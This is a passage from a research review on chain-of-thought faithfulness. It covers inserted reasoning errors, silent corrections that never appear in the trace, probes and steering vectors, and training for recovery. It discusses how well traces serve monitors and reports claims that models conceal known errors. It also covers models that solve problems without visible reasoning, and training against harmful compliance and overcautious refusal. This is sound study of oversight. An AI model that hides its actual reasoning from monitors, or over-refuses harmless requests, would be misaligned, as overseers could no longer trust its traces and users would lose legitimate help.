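Some inconsistent cases are not corrections. In the published example of a silent correction, a seller withdraws a piano from an auction "without reserve" after receiving one low bid. According to the inserted argument, the seller may reject any bid. gpt-oss-20b doesn't mention a flaw in this argument but chooses another option, that the seller may withdraw goods until the sale is complete. Both answers are wrong, because a seller can't withdraw an item from such an auction once someone has bid on it.

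#### Differences between tasks

The table shows faithfulness for each task and the share of inserted arguments that human reviewers judged good enough, based on 20 judgements per task.

| Task | Faithful (%) | Approved by reviewers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 24.2 | 65 |
| Mathematics | 28.1 | 75 |
| Questions about medical abstracts | 51.7 | 100 |
| Claims about scientific tables | 57.9 | 95 |
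| Reviewing papers | 58.0 | 100 |
| Logic | 58.3 | 95 |
| Law | 70.2 | 100 |

Han and colleagues attribute the low scores in programming and mathematics to the nature of these tasks. A local error must be corrected before a solution works, whereas a legal question allows several defensible arguments. The quality of the inserted arguments may be another reason, since reviewers approved the fewest in these two tasks and a model can more easily reject an argument with an obvious error.

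In mathematics, 62% of the inconsistencies after an edit were between the trace and the explanation that follows it, which reached different conclusions. In law, 77% occurred earlier, between the inserted argument and the model's own reasoning.

After adjusting for model and task, Han and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness, which is indistinguishable from zero. Model size doesn't reliably predict faithfulness either. Qwen3-32B scored far higher than Qwen3-8B (73% against 42%), but gpt-oss-120b scored slightly lower than gpt-oss-20b. Nearly half of Qwen3-8B's failures were inconsistencies in the original output, so its lower score is weak evidence of how it responds to edits.

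### Early and late steps

Whether an early or a late step matters more depends on whether the model can continue after the edit. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026) altered one step in a correct chain, such as changing 15 × 2 = 30 to 15 × 2 = 32, and deleted everything after it. They measured how confident the model was in the right answer at that point.

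Their measure uses the margin m, which is the model's score for the best right token minus its score for the best wrong one, divided by a constant that makes models comparable. The influence of a step is

influence = 100 × (m_original − m_altered) / |m_original|

At 100, the margin has disappeared. A negative value means that the model became more confident in the right answer.

They tested three non-reasoning models on three tasks, with 100 examples per task. The table shows the step at which influence peaks.

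| Task | Steps in the chain | Llama-3.1-8B | DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (word problems) | 8 | 6 | 5 | 6 |
| Dyck-n (matching brackets) | 12 | 11 | 11 | 9 |
| PrOntoQA (logic) | 16 | 16 | 16 | 11 |

Ye and colleagues conclude that influence peaks 70% to 85% of the way through a chain and that later steps contribute little. However, the peaks they report range from 63% to 100%. On the logic problems, influence peaked at the last step in two of the three models.

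The design also makes the decline hard to interpret. As Ye and colleagues acknowledge, a step can have a low score because the model doesn't rely on it or because the earlier steps were already sufficient. If step 6 of a word problem already gives the total, altering step 8 will have little effect on the answer, even if the model attends closely to step 8.

Gemma's result on the logic problems has a similar weakness. The model answered 99% of them correctly, but its average influence score was −52.5, which Ye and colleagues take as a sign that its reasoning is post-hoc. They compared a complete chain with one that was both altered and shorter, so the gain in confidence may come from the missing text rather than the error.

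Measuring confidence immediately favours late steps, as forcing an answer does. When Jia and Mu let their model finish, early errors did more harm than late ones, though partly because the model had more left to write. *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes a more suitable test for long traces. The test inserts steps at the start, middle or end of the reasoning, either continuing it or backtracking, and has the model write the rest.

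### Ignoring an error and rejecting it

If the final answer rarely follows the altered reasoning, the model may not be using the text of its reasoning, in which case the trace reveals little about the answer. The model may also be using the text and correcting the error, which a useful chain of thought should allow.

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) reversed the first step in the reasoning of an agent based on GPT-4o and compared the new answer with the old one. A nearly unchanged answer counted as a violation of faithfulness, whether the agent ignored the reversed step or corrected it. The violation rate was 77% in 30 traces, with 96% for science questions and 20% for mathematics. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often identified the contradiction in a later step and returned to its original view, but argues that this still shows the reasoning to be inessential. That doesn't follow,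 because the later step is also part of the reasoning.

Examining a model's internals can help to show whether it ignored an edit or noticed it and recovered. In the addition problems that Kang, Musker and colleagues studied, GPT-OSS-20B's attention shifted in response to an altered number, which is why the model seldom followed it. The model therefore can't have ignored the edit. Reasoning models can also recover without writing any correction, so the trace alone may not show whether they noticed an edit.

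The invented example from the beginning shows how much the result depends on the scoring. Of its 100 continuations, 30 follow the error, 45 correct it explicitly, 15 correct it silently and 10 reach a third answer.

| Study | What it counts | Result for the example |
|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Answers that differ from the original | 40% |
| Cui and colleagues | Altered digits that appear in the answer | 0.65 on a scale from 0.5 to 1 |
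| Han and colleagues | Consistent outputs that differ from the original | 30% to 40% |
| Khanzadeh | Answers that stay the same, as violations | 60% |
| von Recum and colleagues | Right answers, as recoveries | 60% |

The same 60 continuations count as violations in one study and as successes in another. The range for Han and colleagues depends on whether the model justifies its third answers. Ye and colleagues' measure doesn't apply, because their models never continue.

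If everything else were equal, the second model from that example, with 5 explicit and 55 silent corrections, would get the same results throughout the table. RFEval shows the difference only in its breakdown of failures.

*Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) places a hint at the start of the trace and, if the answer changes accordingly, asks the model about the change. This tests whether a model that followed the hint will admit it. The test doesn't cover cases where the answer stayed the same, because the model isn't asked the question in those.

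The studies wouldn't be comparable even if their scores were converted to a common scale, because they used different models, errors, error positions and levels of question difficulty. R1 adopted an altered digit in every word problem it answered, when the digit was in a finished result and the trace was in the prompt. The distilled R1 models followed whole arguments in about 60% of cases, when the arguments were in their own output and covered law and paper reviews as well as mathematics. In the study by Lanham and colleagues, the assistant changed its answer in about 7% of cases on questions that it could nearly always answer without reasoning.

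## Corrections that never appear in the text

Phan and colleagues inserted arithmetic errors at the start of traces and checked the trace's conclusion separately from the final answer. The distilled versions of R1 rarely corrected the error in their reasoning but often gave the right answer anyway. The researchers attribute this to a hidden ability to detect errors. However, the models tend to write a second solution after the closing tag, which could explain most of the results without any detection.

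### From 20 dollars to 18

In one GSM8K problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes muffins with four and sells the rest for $2 each. That leaves 9 eggs, so she makes $18 a day. GPT-5 wrote the opening of a trace that adds up the eggs she uses and ends with the incorrect sum 3 + 4 = 6. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B continued from there. It subtracted 6 from 16, multiplied the remaining 10 eggs by $2, concluded that Janet makes $20 and closed the thinking tag.

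In its answer, the model worked through the problem again. This time it wrote 3 + 4 = 7, found that 9 eggs were left and answered $18. The answer didn't mention the $20 or any error.

The right sum appears after the closing tag, even though the trace never corrects the wrong one. In the unedited run, the model also solves the problem twice, working out $18 in the trace and again in the answer. The answers in both runs open with the same sentence about breaking the problem down step by step. The model seems to usually answer such questions by writing a second solution, whether or not the trace contains an error.

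### How often each model corrects silently

GPT-5 wrote one faulty opening for each problem in GSM8K and MATH-500. It was instructed to sound like someone thinking aloud, make an error in the earliest plausible calculation, give no hint of the error and stop immediately after it. All four models continued from the same openings.

On GSM8K, the three distilled R1 models corrected the error silently in 55% to 77% of cases and explicitly in fewer than 6%. On MATH-500, they corrected it silently in 41% to 58% of cases. By contrast, Qwen3-4B corrected the error explicitly in 42.7% of cases on GSM8K and 81.9% on MATH-500. It corrected the error silently in 20.1% of cases on GSM8K and in either 5.8% or 10.8% on MATH-500 (the paper gives both figures).

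Inserting an error into the first calculation lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 93% to between 77% and 83% for R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, and from 96% to 63% for Qwen3-4B. Although R1-Distill-Qwen-14B did better with the error, its traces contain the correction for at most 7% of its right answers, compared with about two thirds for Qwen3-4B.

### Memorised answers and fresh solutions

The models might have given the right answers because they had seen these public problems in training, or because they ignored the trace and solved the problems again. Phan and colleagues varied the experiment to test both possibilities. The table shows the percentage of GSM8K cases with a wrong trace and a right answer.

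| Variant | Qwen3-4B | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | R1-Distill-Qwen-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original experiment | 20.1 | 55.1 | 77.4 | 74.0 |
| New problems | 48.7 | 68.5 | 71.2 | 71.6 |
| Question hidden | 12.1 | 41.4 | 62.0 | 66.8 |
| Answer starts "Based on my thinking above" | 12.2 | 31.6 | 55.3 | 62.6 |
| Trace closed right after the error | 80.5 | 67.3 | 77.6 | 80.1 |
| "Wait" added after the error | 3.0 | 21.8 | 31.5 | 30.3 |

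GPT-5 made the new problems by changing the names, numbers and setting of each GSM8K problem while keeping the solution steps. Janet's eggs became 30 oranges, of which Carlos keeps 6, juices 8 and sells the rest for $1 each. Silent correction remained common, so the models can't have relied on memorised answers. They could still have solved each problem again from scratch, because the new problems are about as easy to solve as the old ones.

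Hiding the question was meant to make the model depend on the faulty trace, but in the published example the trace contains everything needed to solve the problem. It includes the 3 eggs Janet eats, the 4 she uses for muffins, the subtraction from 16 and the multiplication by $2. The model can reconstruct the problem and solve it correctly, and its answer does go through all the steps again. Only a trace that omits some of the original numbers could show whether the model detects an error without recalculating.

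The phrase "Based on my thinking above" makes the model more likely to use its trace but doesn't force it to. In the published example, the model writes the phrase and then calculates $18 from scratch. The phrase still lowered silent correction in every model, from 55% to 32% in the 8B model and, on MATH-500, from 54% to 32% in the 32B model. The paper calls this decrease slight, but the decrease suggests that many of the original recoveries depended on the model being free to disregard its trace.

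The results from closing the trace early fit this explanation best. On GSM8K, Qwen3-4B answered correctly in 80.5% of cases when it had to start its answer immediately after the error, but in only 63% when it could finish the trace, counting both kinds of correction. The extra reasoning apparently reduced accuracy by building on the error and giving the model a wrong conclusion to repeat. On MATH-500, the three R1 models corrected silently at almost the same rate with and without the rest of the trace. Qwen3-4B's rate there was only 8.4% after an early close, perhaps because it relies more on long reasoning for harder problems.

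The evidence from these variants doesn't support Phan and colleagues' conclusion that the models aren't simply bypassing the trace. A better test would be to make the model state only a number after the closing tag, leaving no room for new calculations. If it still answered 18, that would mean it had corrected the error internally.

It is still plausible that the model reacts internally to the error. To write 3 + 4 = 7, it has to contradict a sum already in its context, and models often repeat what they have written. The attention measurements on GPT-OSS-20B also showed that a model can rely less on a number that looks wrong. A model could do this for each doubtful number as it recalculates, without ever determining that the trace as a whole was wrong.

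### Wrong traces without an inserted error

Silent correction is rare in ordinary runs. R1-Distill-Llama-8B followed a wrong trace with a right answer in 1.9% of its runs on GSM8K, and the share was at most 0.5% for the other models and on MATH-500. These are shares of all runs, most of which had no wrong trace to recover from, although Phan and colleagues call them recovery rates. Of the 8B model's wrong traces on GSM8K, about 11% led to a right answer. In the other cases, 0% to 9% did.

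The contrast with inserted errors is still large. The researchers take it as a sign that inserted errors activate a critical ability that otherwise stays inactive. A simpler explanation is that the model solves the problem again from scratch. R1-Distill-Qwen-14B solves 93% of GSM8K problems, so a second attempt after an inserted error will usually succeed. When the model has made the error itself, the problem is probably hard for it, so a second attempt is likely to fail too, often in the same way.

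### The critique vector

Phan and colleagues looked for the hidden ability inside the models by comparing two runs on each of 1,000 GSM8K training problems. The model had an unedited, correct trace in one run and a faulty trace, whose error it corrected silently, in the other. Both runs ended in the right answer. The researchers averaged the model's internal states over all the tokens of each answer and trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of these values, to tell the two kinds of run apart.

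They measured the probe's success by AUROC, the probability that it scores a random run of one kind higher than a random run of the other. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The probes reached at least 0.996 for all four models on both GSM8K and MATH-500.

This result could mean only that the probe detects a faulty trace in the context. The researchers therefore applied it to runs in which the model had kept the wrong answer. A probe for silent correction should classify almost none of these as corrected, but this one classified 64% to 68% of them that way, compared with about 99% of the real corrections. The researchers compare the lower figures with the 50% expected from random guessing and conclude that the probe detects more than the corrupted text. That may be true, but the probe evidently responds to the corrupted text as well, since it misclassified most of the failures.

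A new probe, trained only on runs with faulty traces, is more informative. It separated corrected from uncorrected runs with an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.99 on GSM8K and 0.86 to 0.96 on MATH-500. However, it also reads the internal states during the answer. By then, a model that corrects the error is writing numbers that contradict the trace, while a model that doesn't is repeating the trace's numbers. The probe may be detecting this contradiction rather than its cause. Reading the internal state at the closing tag, before the answer begins, would help settle this.

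The critique vector is the average difference between the two kinds of run in the original comparison. At a given layer of the model, with N problems q, it is

v = (1/N) Σ_q [ h_edited(q) − h_unedited(q) ]

where h is the averaged internal state. To find out what the vector represents, the researchers converted it into scores for words in the model's vocabulary. In R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, the words with the highest scores include "Wait", "however" and Chinese words for "but". In Qwen3-4B, they include "wrongly" and "Nope".

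The researchers then added the vector to the model's internal state at every step, multiplied by a coefficient α:

h′ = h + αv

A positive α pushes the model towards the state it was in during silent corrections, and a negative α pushes it away. On GSM8K problems with an inserted error, Qwen3-4B's accuracy rose from 77% to nearly 90% with α = 1 and fell to just over 50% with α = −1. These runs used random sampling, which may be why the starting accuracy is higher than the 63% above. The vector also affected how well models found mistakes in finished solutions. On ProcessBench, a collection of mathematics solutions with marked errors, adding the vector raised each model's accuracy by about 2 percentage points, and subtracting it lowered accuracy by 1.5 to 4 points. Using the model's representation of the word "wrong" instead had no consistent effect.

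The vector has a causal effect on how readily a model contradicts earlier text, but it is less clear that silent correction depends on it. In one published example, the model must work out how much money Bailey started with, given that Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100. The inserted error gives 5 × 8 as 30. Without the vector, R1-Distill-Qwen-32B confirms the wrong result of $70. With the vector added, it corrects the error explicitly, writing in its trace that 5 × 8 is actually 40, and answers $60. Since the vector points towards words such as "Wait" and "but", it may work mainly by making the model more likely to write them. Researchers could test its role in silent correction by letting a model finish a faulty trace and then subtracting the vector only while the model writes the answer.

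The vector makes little difference on ordinary problems. Across four models and four benchmarks, seven of the 16 results improved, seven stayed the same and two got worse, although the paper describes the gains as consistent. The largest gain on GSM8K was for Qwen3-4B, from 57.7% to 62.9%, but that baseline is hard to reconcile with the 96% the paper reports for the same model elsewhere.

### A signal that doesn't repair errors

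Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, studied errors that models make on their own. They trained a probe on the model's internal state at the end of a solution to predict whether the answer was wrong. Its AUROC was 0.95 on new MATH-500 problems for Qwen2.5-3B, a non-reasoning model, and 0.85 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B.

The models' own statements were much less informative about errors. When asked to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, Qwen2.5-3B averaged 4.87 on correct solutions and 4.55 on wrong ones. In one example, it had to calculate how much milk a farmer collects in a week from 52 cows that each give 5 liters a day. The model multiplied the daily total of 260 liters by 30 instead of 7 and rated its confidence 5 out of 5, while the probe estimated a 93% probability of an error.

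The researchers describe this as models knowing that they are wrong and concealing it, but one of their own results makes it more likely that the probe is responding to the difficulty of the problem. The probe already reached an AUROC of 0.79 after the first step, usually before there was any error to detect. At that point it can only estimate how likely the model is to fail, and difficulty is an obvious clue. In non-reasoning models, wrong solutions still scored higher than right ones to the same problem, although the comparison covered only 13 to 24 problems per model. Yuan and colleagues found no significant difference for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with 14 problems, so that model's probe may be measuring mostly difficulty.

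They then tried to use the signal to improve the answers of Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B in four ways:

- Removing the error direction from the internal state while the model wrote raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and in the 3B model the strongest setting lowered it by 6.
- Choosing the solution with the best probe score out of 12 gave the 3B model 62% accuracy, compared with 75% for the most common answer. At least one of the 12 was right in 88% of cases.
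- Asking the model to revise every solution lowered accuracy by 3 points. Asking only when the solution was known to be wrong raised it by 1.
- Replacing half of the internal state with that from a correct solution reduced the 3B model's accuracy from 65% to 0%.

Yuan and colleagues conclude that the signal indicates an error but plays no causal role in correcting it. The last of the four tests is weak evidence for this, because mixing in half of another solution's internal state disturbs everything the model is representing, not just the error signal. A more selective test, which subtracted only the error direction, raised the 7B model's accuracy on such problems from 33% to 47%. These percentages fit a sample of 15 problems, so the gain would be two problems and could easily be chance.

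The two papers changed different internal signals on different problems, which may explain why they seem to disagree about whether such changes can correct errors. The critique vector pushes a model to dispute what it has written. This helps when an error has been inserted into its reasoning on an easy problem, because the model can find the right solution once it reconsiders. When the model has failed on its own, disputing the text doesn't supply the method it was missing. Both papers found small, uneven gains on problems with unedited reasoning, where their experiments are most comparable.

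### Why other studies see open doubt

Von Recum and colleagues found that expressions of doubt rose sharply after an edit, and they published several examples of explicit corrections. Both teams tested R1-Distill-Llama-8B and R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, so their results must differ mainly because of how they designed their experiments and what they counted.

A rise in doubt doesn't mean the trace corrects the error. In one variant with an added "Wait", R1-Distill-Qwen-32B wrote that something didn't seem right, repeated that Janet uses 6 eggs, confirmed the $20 and then answered $18. Von Recum and colleagues would have counted this as both doubt and a recovery, because they didn't compare the trace's conclusion with the answer.

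The models also continued different kinds of text in the two experiments. In one, they continued their own long, conversational traces on olympiad problems, where the reasoning before the edit was correct. In the other, they continued a few tidy sentences by GPT-5 that led straight to an error. Rewording traces in a neater style has been shown to reduce doubt in the text that follows, and GPT-5's openings may have had the same effect. The models may also do little checking on easy problems, however the trace begins. R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's unedited trace about the eggs is four short paragraphs long and contains no expression of doubt.

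Adding "Wait" after the error lowered the 32B model's rate of silent correction on GSM8K from 74% to 30%. Accuracy rose, so the model must have written many of these corrections in the trace instead. This shows that the R1 models can correct such errors explicitly if something prompts them to check. On MATH-500, however, adding "Wait" raised the rate of silent correction by 1 to 8 points, so the lack of a prompt doesn't fully explain why corrections are silent.

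Whether a correction appears in the text also depends on what the model has learned to write. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) describes tests on tasks such as small Sudoku puzzles, where a correction starts with the model stating that it has made a mistake. It reports no case in which the model corrected an error without this statement.

Researchers could resolve much of the conflict by inserting the same arithmetic errors at the start and in the middle of the models' own GSM8K traces, then checking both the conclusion of each trace and the answer.

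### Reading a trace as a record

Someone who read only the trace about Janet's eggs would expect the model to answer $20. The trace accurately records what the model wrote before its answer, but it leaves out the calculation that produced the $18. That calculation appears in the answer, so a reader or a monitoring program can find the discrepancy by comparing the trace's conclusion with the answer's. RFEval's silent corrections, where a model departs from an inserted argument without giving a reason, are harder to explain this way.

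Such discrepancies are uncommon when nobody edits the trace. In the ordinary runs by Phan and colleagues, the trace and the answer were either both right or both wrong at least 97% of the time. This makes the trace a good guide to what the model will answer, although it doesn't prove that the written steps produced the answer. The trace may be a less useful guide on harder problems, since AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

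Comparing conclusions also misses errors that do not change the result. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 24 unedited traces that contained a reasoning error but ended in the right answer. The argument for the answer failed in only two of them. One question was whether a violin's resonance frequency goes up or down when the player attaches a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude decreases, which is a different quantity. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass. A reader would have to check the argument to notice the error, because the trace's conclusion, the final answer and the correct answer all agree.

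## How training changes recovery from inserted errors

Reasoning models with similar benchmark scores can differ widely in how often they return to their original line of reasoning after an error is inserted, which suggests that training affects this ability. Several teams have changed a model's training and then inserted errors into its reasoning. Reinforcement learning that starts from flawed reasoning usually improves recovery, while teaching a model to imitate corrections has had mixed results. Part of the improvement may come from models relying less on the start of the trace, whether it is right or wrong.

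### Starting from an error on purpose

Ordinary reinforcement learning on mathematics has a model attempt each problem several times, then makes the successful attempts more likely. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, instead placed one faulty step at the start of Qwen3-4B's reasoning and let the model continue from there. They gave a reward of 1 for a right final answer and −1 for anything else. They trained on 500 competition problems and compared calculation errors, such as a dropped term, with reasoning errors, such as a misapplied rule.

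They tested each model on 100 other problems, with and without a faulty step written by GPT-4o-mini. In one problem, a square and a regular heptagon share a side. The faulty step gives each interior angle of a regular n-sided polygon as 180n/(n − 2) degrees instead of 180(n − 2)/n. For a heptagon that comes to 252 degrees, which is impossible because the interior angles of a regular polygon are always less than 180 degrees.

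The last column of the table divides the accuracy after an error by the accuracy on clean problems.

| Training | Clean problems (%) | After an inserted error (%) | Share kept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31 | 20 | 65 |
| Clean problems only | 41 | 19 | 46 |
| Calculation errors | 37 | 21 | 57 |
| Reasoning errors | 38 | 23 | 61 |
| Both kinds of error | 41 | 24 | 59 |

Amjith and colleagues conclude that training on flawed reasoning improves recovery without reducing ordinary accuracy, and that training on clean problems alone makes a model less robust. The evidence for both conclusions is weak. Each accuracy has a standard error of 4 to 5 points, so the difference between 24% and 19% could easily be chance, as they acknowledge. The difference between 19% and 20% is one problem, and the advantage of reasoning errors over calculation errors is two problems.

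The untrained model also kept the largest share of its accuracy after an inserted error. Training on flawed reasoning may have carried some of the general improvement over to problems with an error. Clean training, by contrast, added 10 points on clean problems and none on problems with an error.

All of these scores are surprisingly low. *DenoiseRL* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 70% for the base version of Qwen3-4B on MATH-500, the source of the 100 problems. Amjith and colleagues limited responses to 1,024 tokens during training. If they applied the same limit in the tests, a model that used tokens to correct the error may have run out before answering.

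### A model's own rare failures

Kim and colleagues used openings from a model's own failed traces. They wanted to get more out of problems that the model almost always solves, where reinforcement learning stalls. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method, the model makes a group of attempts, and attempt i with reward rᵢ changes the model in proportion to its advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all rewards) / (standard deviation of all rewards)

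If every attempt succeeds, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing. With a success rate of p, the strength of the learning signal is roughly proportional to √(p(1 − p)), which is 0.22 at p = 0.95 and 0.5 at p = 0.5. Starting from a failed opening lowers p and so strengthens the signal.

R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B attempted 7,500 training problems 128 times each. The researchers selected the 2,147 problems that it solved 121 to 127 times. For each problem, they took one failed trace and kept its opening, up to a point from which about half of the continuations still succeeded. Training from these openings raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 40.6% to 44.5%. Training on the same problems without the openings raised it only to 40.7%.

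They also had the trained models continue from the first 30% of a failed or correct trace. The table compares their accuracy, in percent, with the untrained model's.

| Training | From scratch | Failed opening | Correct opening | Gap between openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.3 | 38.3 | 70.3 | 32.0 |
| Easy problems, no openings | 51.9 | 38.8 | 68.4 | 29.6 |
| New problems of medium difficulty | 53.1 | 36.2 | 72.2 | 36.0 |
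| Failed openings with about 50% success | 53.4 | 46.9 | 65.5 | 18.6 |
| First halves of failed traces | 52.9 | 49.6 | 65.2 | 15.6 |

The model trained on medium-difficulty problems did about as well from scratch as the two trained on failed openings, but it lost the most accuracy after a failed opening. Better recovery therefore does not come only from being better at mathematics.

The models that trained on failed openings also benefited less from correct ones. Kim and colleagues call this a mild trade-off, but for the model in the fourth row, the drawback was at least as large as the benefit. Its loss from a failed opening shrank from 12.0 to 6.5 points, while its gain from a correct one shrank from 20.0 to 12.1. The training seems to have made the model less dependent on its opening in general, which is different from making it better at telling good reasoning from bad.

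The comparison is also flawed because each model continued its own failed traces, so the openings differed. If training had removed the worst failures and left those that start reasonably well, the trained models would seem to recover better even if they had not become better at recovering.

### Imitating corrections

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computation because the model has to generate every attempt. Supervised training, in which the model learns to imitate finished examples, takes less. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* describes an attempt to teach self-correction with supervised training. The approach was inspired by self-driving research, where developers push a simulated car off course and train it to steer back.

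The researchers trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4×4 Sudoku puzzles. One fifth of the worked solutions contained one to four errors. For each error, they replaced the correct step with a wrong one, then added "Ah! I made a mistake" and the correct step. They trained the models on the remark and the correction but not on the wrong step, so that the models wouldn't learn to make the error.

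Compared with training on correct solutions only, this added less than 5 points of accuracy on multiplication. On Sudoku it added about 10 points for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.2 and nothing for Gemma 3.

To find out why, the researchers cut solutions right after the first error and had the models continue. Some errors were synthetic, and others were natural errors made by versions of the models trained only on correct solutions. On Sudoku, Qwen recognised 94% of the synthetic errors but only 8% of the natural ones. On multiplication, Gemma recognised 83% of the synthetic errors but only 20% of the natural ones. Qwen recognised 78% of natural multiplication errors but corrected only 40%, compared with 99% of synthetic ones.

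In many of the cases where Qwen pointed out an error but didn't correct it, it then wrote the same wrong step again. The paper says this almost always happened, but judging by its figures, it happened in at most about 40% of such cases. Sampling tokens randomly instead of always choosing the most probable one made little difference.

The synthetic errors looked realistic. For each of 100 natural multiplication errors per model, the researchers drew 10,000 synthetic ones, and at least 95% of the natural errors had an exact match among them. They conclude that synthetic and natural errors differ in context, meaning which errors a model makes at which point.

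Synthetic errors are inserted at random steps, whereas natural errors occur at steps the model gets wrong on its own. Even after the model writes that it has made a mistake, the same wrong result may still be its most probable one.

Beresnev, Makharev and colleagues (2026), in *Search, Fail, Recover*, had more success with supervised training on a model's own failures. The model explores partial solutions, and an exact checker marks the branches that fail. Training then teaches the model to issue a command that returns to an earlier step. After this command, the software deletes the failed branch and can leave a short note on what went wrong.

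In one task, the model has to find a path through a network while seeing only the next possible moves. Qwen3-0.6B solved 3.8% of these problems after training on correct paths and 76.5% after training that included its failures. But the task reveals dead ends, so the model mainly has to learn where to return, whereas in the synthetic-error experiment it had to notice the error without help.

Both teams used 4×4 Sudoku, where their results are much closer. Beresnev and colleagues' full method, which runs in rounds that each use failures from the latest version of the model, raised Qwen3-4B's success rate from 65% to 82%. A fresh model trained once on all the collected data solved 69% to 74%. That gain of 4 to 9 points is no larger than the 10 points that two of the smaller models gained from synthetic errors. The comparison is rough because the models differ in size and only one of the methods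 deletes the failed text.

### Whose errors a model learns from

Xu and colleagues compared sources of error within one experiment. They had Qwen2.5-1.5B, a weak model, write wrong solutions and trained stronger base models to continue from the openings. After each round, they adjusted the share ρ of the wrong solution that the model received on a problem:

new ρ = ρ + 0.2 × (success rate − 0.75)

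They kept ρ between 0 and 0.5. The opening got longer if the model recovered more than 75% of the time, and shorter otherwise.

The table shows average accuracy for the 4B model on five benchmarks, without inserted text.

| Openings used in training | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 39.6 |
| Correct solutions by the weak model | 36.6 |
| Random tokens | 40.5 |
| Wrong solutions by the model before training | 40.7 |
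| Wrong solutions by the weak model | 42.2 |

Xu and colleagues conclude that errors from another model are more useful than a model's own. But the difference is only 1.5 points, and random tokens did almost as well as the model's own errors.

The ranking may also depend on how old the errors are. In a separate run with openings of fixed length, the model's own errors did the most harm at first. They lowered its success rate by 14.9 points on average over the whole run, compared with 6.9 for the weak model's errors. In the last 200 steps, the drops were 2.2 points for its own errors and 3.9 for the weak model's. By then the model had largely learned to recover from its old errors, so training on them could bring little further improvement. Kim and colleagues collected new failures partway through training and gained another half a point, which is too little to establish whether the age of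 the errors affects the ranking.

Practice at recovering may matter more than who wrote the error, and neither result means that a model must learn from its own errors. In both experiments, the model wrote its own continuations and the reward depended on whether they succeeded, so it could try different ways out of a bad start and learn from which ones worked. In the supervised experiment on synthetic errors, it saw one scripted correction per error.

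To test this, researchers could train some copies of a model on its own failed openings and others on another model's, with the two sets matched for how much they lower the first model's success rate. They could then test every copy on both kinds. No existing pair of studies comes close to this comparison, because the training method usually changes along with the model size, the task or the age of the errors.

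### Training without inserted errors

A model can also get better or worse at recovering without training on flawed openings. Li and Goyal trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to imitate correct traces from one of three teachers, AM-Thinking-32B, QwQ-32B or Qwen3-32B. AM-Thinking-32B is strong at mathematics but often fails to return to the original question after a distraction, and its students had the same weakness. After 300 training steps, they recovered significantly less often than the other teachers' students, although their benchmark scores were similar.

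All the training traces led to correct answers, so some other property of the traces must cause the weakness. A teacher that seldom backtracks might produce correct traces with few examples of backtracking, but Li and Goyal didn't test this.

They then used reinforcement learning to train AM-Thinking's students on ordinary mathematics problems, starting once further imitation no longer helped. Recovery rose by 15 to 29 percentage points, while benchmark scores rose by only 5 to 8. The students caught up with the other two teachers' students.

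Li and Goyal suggest that reinforcement learning helps because the model encounters failed attempts, whereas in imitation it sees only successes. Results from Kim and colleagues make this doubtful as a full explanation. The model they trained on medium-difficulty problems failed often during training, yet it became slightly worse at recovering from a failed opening.

The difference may come from the type of test. Li and Goyal's test requires the model to return to the right question, while Kim and colleagues' test requires it to abandon a failed approach. Ordinary reinforcement learning might teach only the first skill. AM-Thinking's students also started with unusually poor recovery, so they had more room to improve.

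In a third experiment, Li and Goyal trained 3B models on either 600 to 800 carefully selected examples or more than 8,000 mixed ones. With the small sets, recovery varied greatly between checkpoints (versions saved during training) that had similar benchmark scores, but with the large sets it varied little. The sets differed in both size and selection, so the experiment doesn't show which caused the instability.

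Training data can also contain errors that the model learns to imitate. Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, trained OLMo-2-1B on GSM8K solutions with six types of error, placed in the first or the last equation. They corrupted the reasoning, the final answer or both, at ten rates from 10% to 100% of the examples, which gave 360 corrupted versions and a clean one. After this supervised training, they trained each model with reinforcement learning on clean problems.

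A problem counted as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. With supervised training alone, the average solve rate fell from 43.6% for clean data to 13.8% when every example was corrupted. After reinforcement learning, the models reached about 60% however much of the data had been corrupted, and the worst was 1.8 points below the model that started from clean data.

Misra and colleagues showed that reinforcement learning can remove a model's tendency to reason incorrectly, at least in a small model on easy problems. They didn't insert errors into traces at test time, so their experiment doesn't measure recovery within a trace.

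They also argue that the first stage mainly teaches the format of a solution, because models that started from a few trivial sums did even better. Reinforcement learning after supervised training on just eight incorrect sums led to 69.3%, compared with 60.9% after eight correct sums and 35.0% without any supervised training. It is hard to see why incorrect sums would be better, so chance differences between runs may be large.

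### From false steps to unsafe reasoning

Peng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Large Reasoning Models Learn Better Alignment from Flawed Thinking*, applied the same idea to whether a model complies with or refuses a request. They began the model's reasoning with text that favoured complying when the request was harmful, and with text that favoured refusing when the request was harmless but might sound risky. The model got a high reward only if its final response was safe or helpful despite this opening. They used such openings for half of the 2,000 requests and none of the 3,000 mathematics problems in the training data.

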